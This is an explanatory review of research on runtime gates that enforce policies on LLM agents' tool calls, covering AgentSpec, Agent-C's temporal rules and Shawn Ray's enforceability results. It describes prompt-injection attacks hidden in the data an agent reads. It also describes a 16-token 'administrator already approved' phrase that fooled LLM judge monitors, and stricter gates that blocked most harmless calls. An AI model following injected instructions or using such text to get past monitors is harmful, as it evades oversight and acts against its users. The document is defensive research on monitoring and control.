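*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule, triggered by a money transfer, asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or ask the model to reconsider.

To test the system on code, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote the rules by hand. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them for inspection. The rate was 91% without two categories in which the programs did not contain the fault that the instructions asked for. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the side-channel vulnerability category. The researchers inspected the flagged programs themselves and allowed 58 as harmless.

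The rules stopped a household robot from carrying out any hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, and an agent's whole run took 10 to 25 seconds. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, which stopped 87% of the risky programs in a separate test set. Some of these rules were crude. One meant to prevent harmful pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

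The guarantee depends on what the condition detects. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletions by searching a program's text for a command such as os.system("rm"). A program that deletes files through a different library would pass that check, so the gate would lack complete mediation.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules about the order of calls. Its language includes these forms:

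- **Before:** an earlier call must already have happened. For example, the agent must have identified the customer before it looks up an order.
- **After:** a later call must follow. For example, the agent must close each file that it opens.
- **Forall:** every call of some kind must meet a condition.

A rule can also refer to the tools' data, such as which customer owns an order. Before each call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record of past calls and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. An SMT solver then checks whether the formulas can all be true together. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another. With open-weight models it can discard just the faulty part of the text, but with commercial models it has to request the whole call again. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead.

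Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. The table gives their results for two commercial models. A task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy.

| Model | Followed the policy, no gate | Followed the policy, Agent-C | Completed the task, no gate | Completed the task, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
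| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models followed the policy 38% of the time on average without a gate, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

Agent-C refuses every call that breaks its formal rules, so its design should produce perfect scores, but the formal rules may not match the written policy. For example, the retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formal version checks that the method is the original one or that its name contains "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the refund tool itself has to do that.

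### What a gate can enforce with exact predicates

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Shawn Ray asks which policies any gate on an agent's tool calls could enforce. The paper is a July 2026 preprint that was still under review.

Ray first assumes that the gate's tests are always right. The gate receives the calls that have already run, the proposed call, and the results of a fixed list of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. A blocked call has no outside effect, and the agent may propose another. The gate must be sound, and it must be transparent at every step, so it may not block or alter any call in a valid execution.

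Under these conditions, a gate can enforce a policy that some execution satisfies if and only if

1. the policy is a safety property, and
2. an automaton of the gate's own kind recognises the finite executions that can still be extended to satisfy the policy.

The gate enforces such a policy as a security automaton would, except that it blocks a rejected call instead of halting the agent. Conversely, a sound and transparent gate can enforce only safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite execution x violates it even though every finite prefix of x has a valid continuation. Suppose the agent proposes the calls of x in order. Each call leaves a prefix that can still be extended to a valid execution, so a transparent gate must allow it. The gate therefore allows all of x, which violates the policy, so the gate is not sound.

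A gate may also replace a call with a different one. Ray proves that this does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies, although a good substitute can be more useful to the user than a refusal.

### Every payment needs a confirmation

Ray's example of a policy that no gate can enforce is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". It is not a safety property, because a later confirm can always repair an execution with an unconfirmed payment. An edit automaton enforces it by holding each payment until the agent proposes the confirmation. The table compares this approach with a gate's two main choices.

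| What the agent proposes | Edit automaton's output | Output if the gate allows pay | Output if the gate blocks pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay, and never confirm | nothing | pay, which breaks the rule | nothing |
| pay, then confirm | pay;confirm | pay;confirm | confirm, without the payment |

The monitor has to choose before the two cases differ, as with the rule that a program must close every file it opens. Replacing the payment doesn't help, because a substitute with a different effect would alter a valid execution, and one with the same effect would still be a payment.

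The edit automaton can enforce this policy because a single confirm covers all earlier payments, which makes the policy a renewal property. If each confirmation had to name its payment, an agent could always start a new payment before confirming the previous one, and the edit automaton would fail too, as it did with overlapping files.

Agent-C's After rules have the same weakness as the payment rule. If an agent opens a file and then tries to finish without closing it, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but the file stays open. Ray places Agent-C among the gates that enforce safety properties, which is accurate for its Before rules but not for its After rules. A developer can often avoid the problem by changing the policy to require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property that a gate can enforce.

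### How much of this is new?

Ray's step-by-step transparency is nearly the same requirement as precise enforcement. Ligatti and colleagues had already shown in 2003 that, on uniform systems, even edit automata can precisely enforce only computable safety properties. Ray says he imports the classical results. The edit automaton does better on payments only because effective enforcement lets it delay them.

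Ray also covers calls that carry data, such as a recipient and an amount. The 2003 definitions could already represent these calls because they allowed infinitely many actions, but they provided no finite way to write rules about the calls and no method for analysing those rules.

Ray's automata keep a counter for each recipient. Suppose nobody may receive more than $100 a day. For each transfer, the gate adds the amount to the recipient's total and blocks the call if the sum exceeds $100.

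| Proposed transfer | Recipient's total if it runs | Gate's response | Recorded total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 to Ann | 60 | allows it | Ann 60 |
| $90 to Ben | 90 | allows it | Ben 90 |
| $50 to Ann | 110 | blocks it | Ann 60 |
| $40 to Ann | 100 | allows it | Ann 100 |

The gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient on each day, so it never has to reset one. The gate needs a trusted clock to label each transfer with the day.

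Someone who writes many rules may also want to check whether a rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so one can write a rule that blocks a call exactly when a given program halts. Checking whether that rule can ever block a call would mean solving the halting problem. Enforcing the rule is still easy, because the gate only carries out one step of the simulation for each call.

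The question becomes decidable, with memory polynomial in the size of the rules, if counters can only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed limits. Two observations make this possible:

- Once a total exceeds the limit, its exact value no longer matters. With a limit of 100, the analysis can treat every larger total as 101.
- One recipient's total never affects another's. If the rule can block a transfer to anyone, it can do so in an execution with a single recipient, so the analysis needs to consider only one.

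This restricted language covers daily caps, rate limits, authentication before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes permission. It excludes a cap on spending net of refunds, because a refund would lower the counter.

### When a model has to judge the call

Some policies depend on the meaning of a text. To enforce a rule against emailing personal data to strangers, a gate must determine whether a message contains personal data, and no exact test for this exists. Usually a judge, typically another language model, gives each call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls whose score reaches a threshold.

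The judge misses some violations and blocks some harmless calls. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses but increases the false blocks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of misses, and no gate that uses the same information can go below it, however it combines or reprocesses the scores.

To test his calculations, Ray uses an artificial judge whose scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for harmless calls and 2.5 for violations. These distributions give the following trade-off:

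| Violations missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

The judge can be sure of catching every violation only if it blocks every call. Long tasks worsen the trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless calls. If an agent proposes 20 violations and the judge's errors are independent, keeping the chance of missing any of them to 5% means the judge can miss at most about 0.26% of violations. At that rate, this judge blocks 62% of harmless calls.

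Better information can improve the trade-off. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, in which one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction from untrusted tool output. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the other 108.

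### Setting the threshold from examples

Conformal risk control sets the threshold from examples of known violations. With n examples and a permitted miss rate of δ for a single call, the threshold is the ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋-th lowest score. If ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋ is 0, the gate blocks everything. For instance, 17 examples and a 5% limit give 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to 0. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, and it holds only if future violations statistically resemble the examples.

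Ray tried this with 23 judges on 97 harmless user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The chance that a judge scored a random attack above a random harmless task ranged from 66% to 86%. Ray used half of these texts to set the threshold. With a 5% limit, the gate blocked everything for all 23 judges. With a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless tasks. The judges saw only a short instruction, without the conversation or the tool call, so these figures do not measure how well they would work with full context.

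An attacker can also write text to mislead the judge. Ray added a 16-token phrase to each attack saying an administrator had already approved it, and kept the threshold fixed. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23% to 80%. The changes for the other three were within the margin of error. This attack doesn't work on a spending cap because the gate adds up the amounts itself.

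### Why runs without a gate can mislead

A developer might record an agent without a gate, score its calls, and predict from the scores how a gate would perform. This works only if blocking a call does not change what the agent proposes next. Ray gives an example with two agents that each propose two calls, and a judge that gives every call the same score:

- The first call is a violation half the time.
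- If the gate allows the first call, both agents propose a harmless second call.
- If the gate blocks it, agent A still proposes a harmless second call, but agent B proposes a violation half the time.

Without a gate, the two agents behave identically, so no analysis of ungated runs could reveal how they differ with one. Because the scores carry no information, the gate must block both agents' first calls to let no violation through. It can then allow agent A's second call but must also block agent B's. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless calls per run for agent A and 1 for agent B.

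The statistical guarantee can also fail if an agent rephrases a blocked request, because its later violations may no longer resemble the examples used to set the threshold.

A gate can take such reactions into account if the developer has a model of them. In a two-step example that Ray solved exactly, the gate was allowed to let a violation through in at most 5% of runs. A gate that stored the previous score and its own decision blocked 0.55 harmless calls per run on average. One that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14. These figures describe an invented model, and no one has such a model for a real agent in AgentDojo.

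### What happened with a gate in the loop

Ray then ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model through AgentDojo, with and without a gate. Each setting covered the same 949 pairs of a user's task and an attack hidden in the data the agent read.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
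| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks by refusing most calls. In the 560 runs set in an office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction from the lighter gate was not statistically significant across the whole benchmark. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks without a gate, so a stronger agent might react differently to both gates.

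Ray repeated 389 of these runs, covering the settings in which attacks could succeed, to compare outcomes in pairs. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does later. But the number of attacks that succeeded without a gate also changed between the two experiments, from 45 to 38 on the same 389 combinations, so some of the gate-only attacks may be ordinary variation between runs. Running the ungated agent several times would show how much variation to expect.
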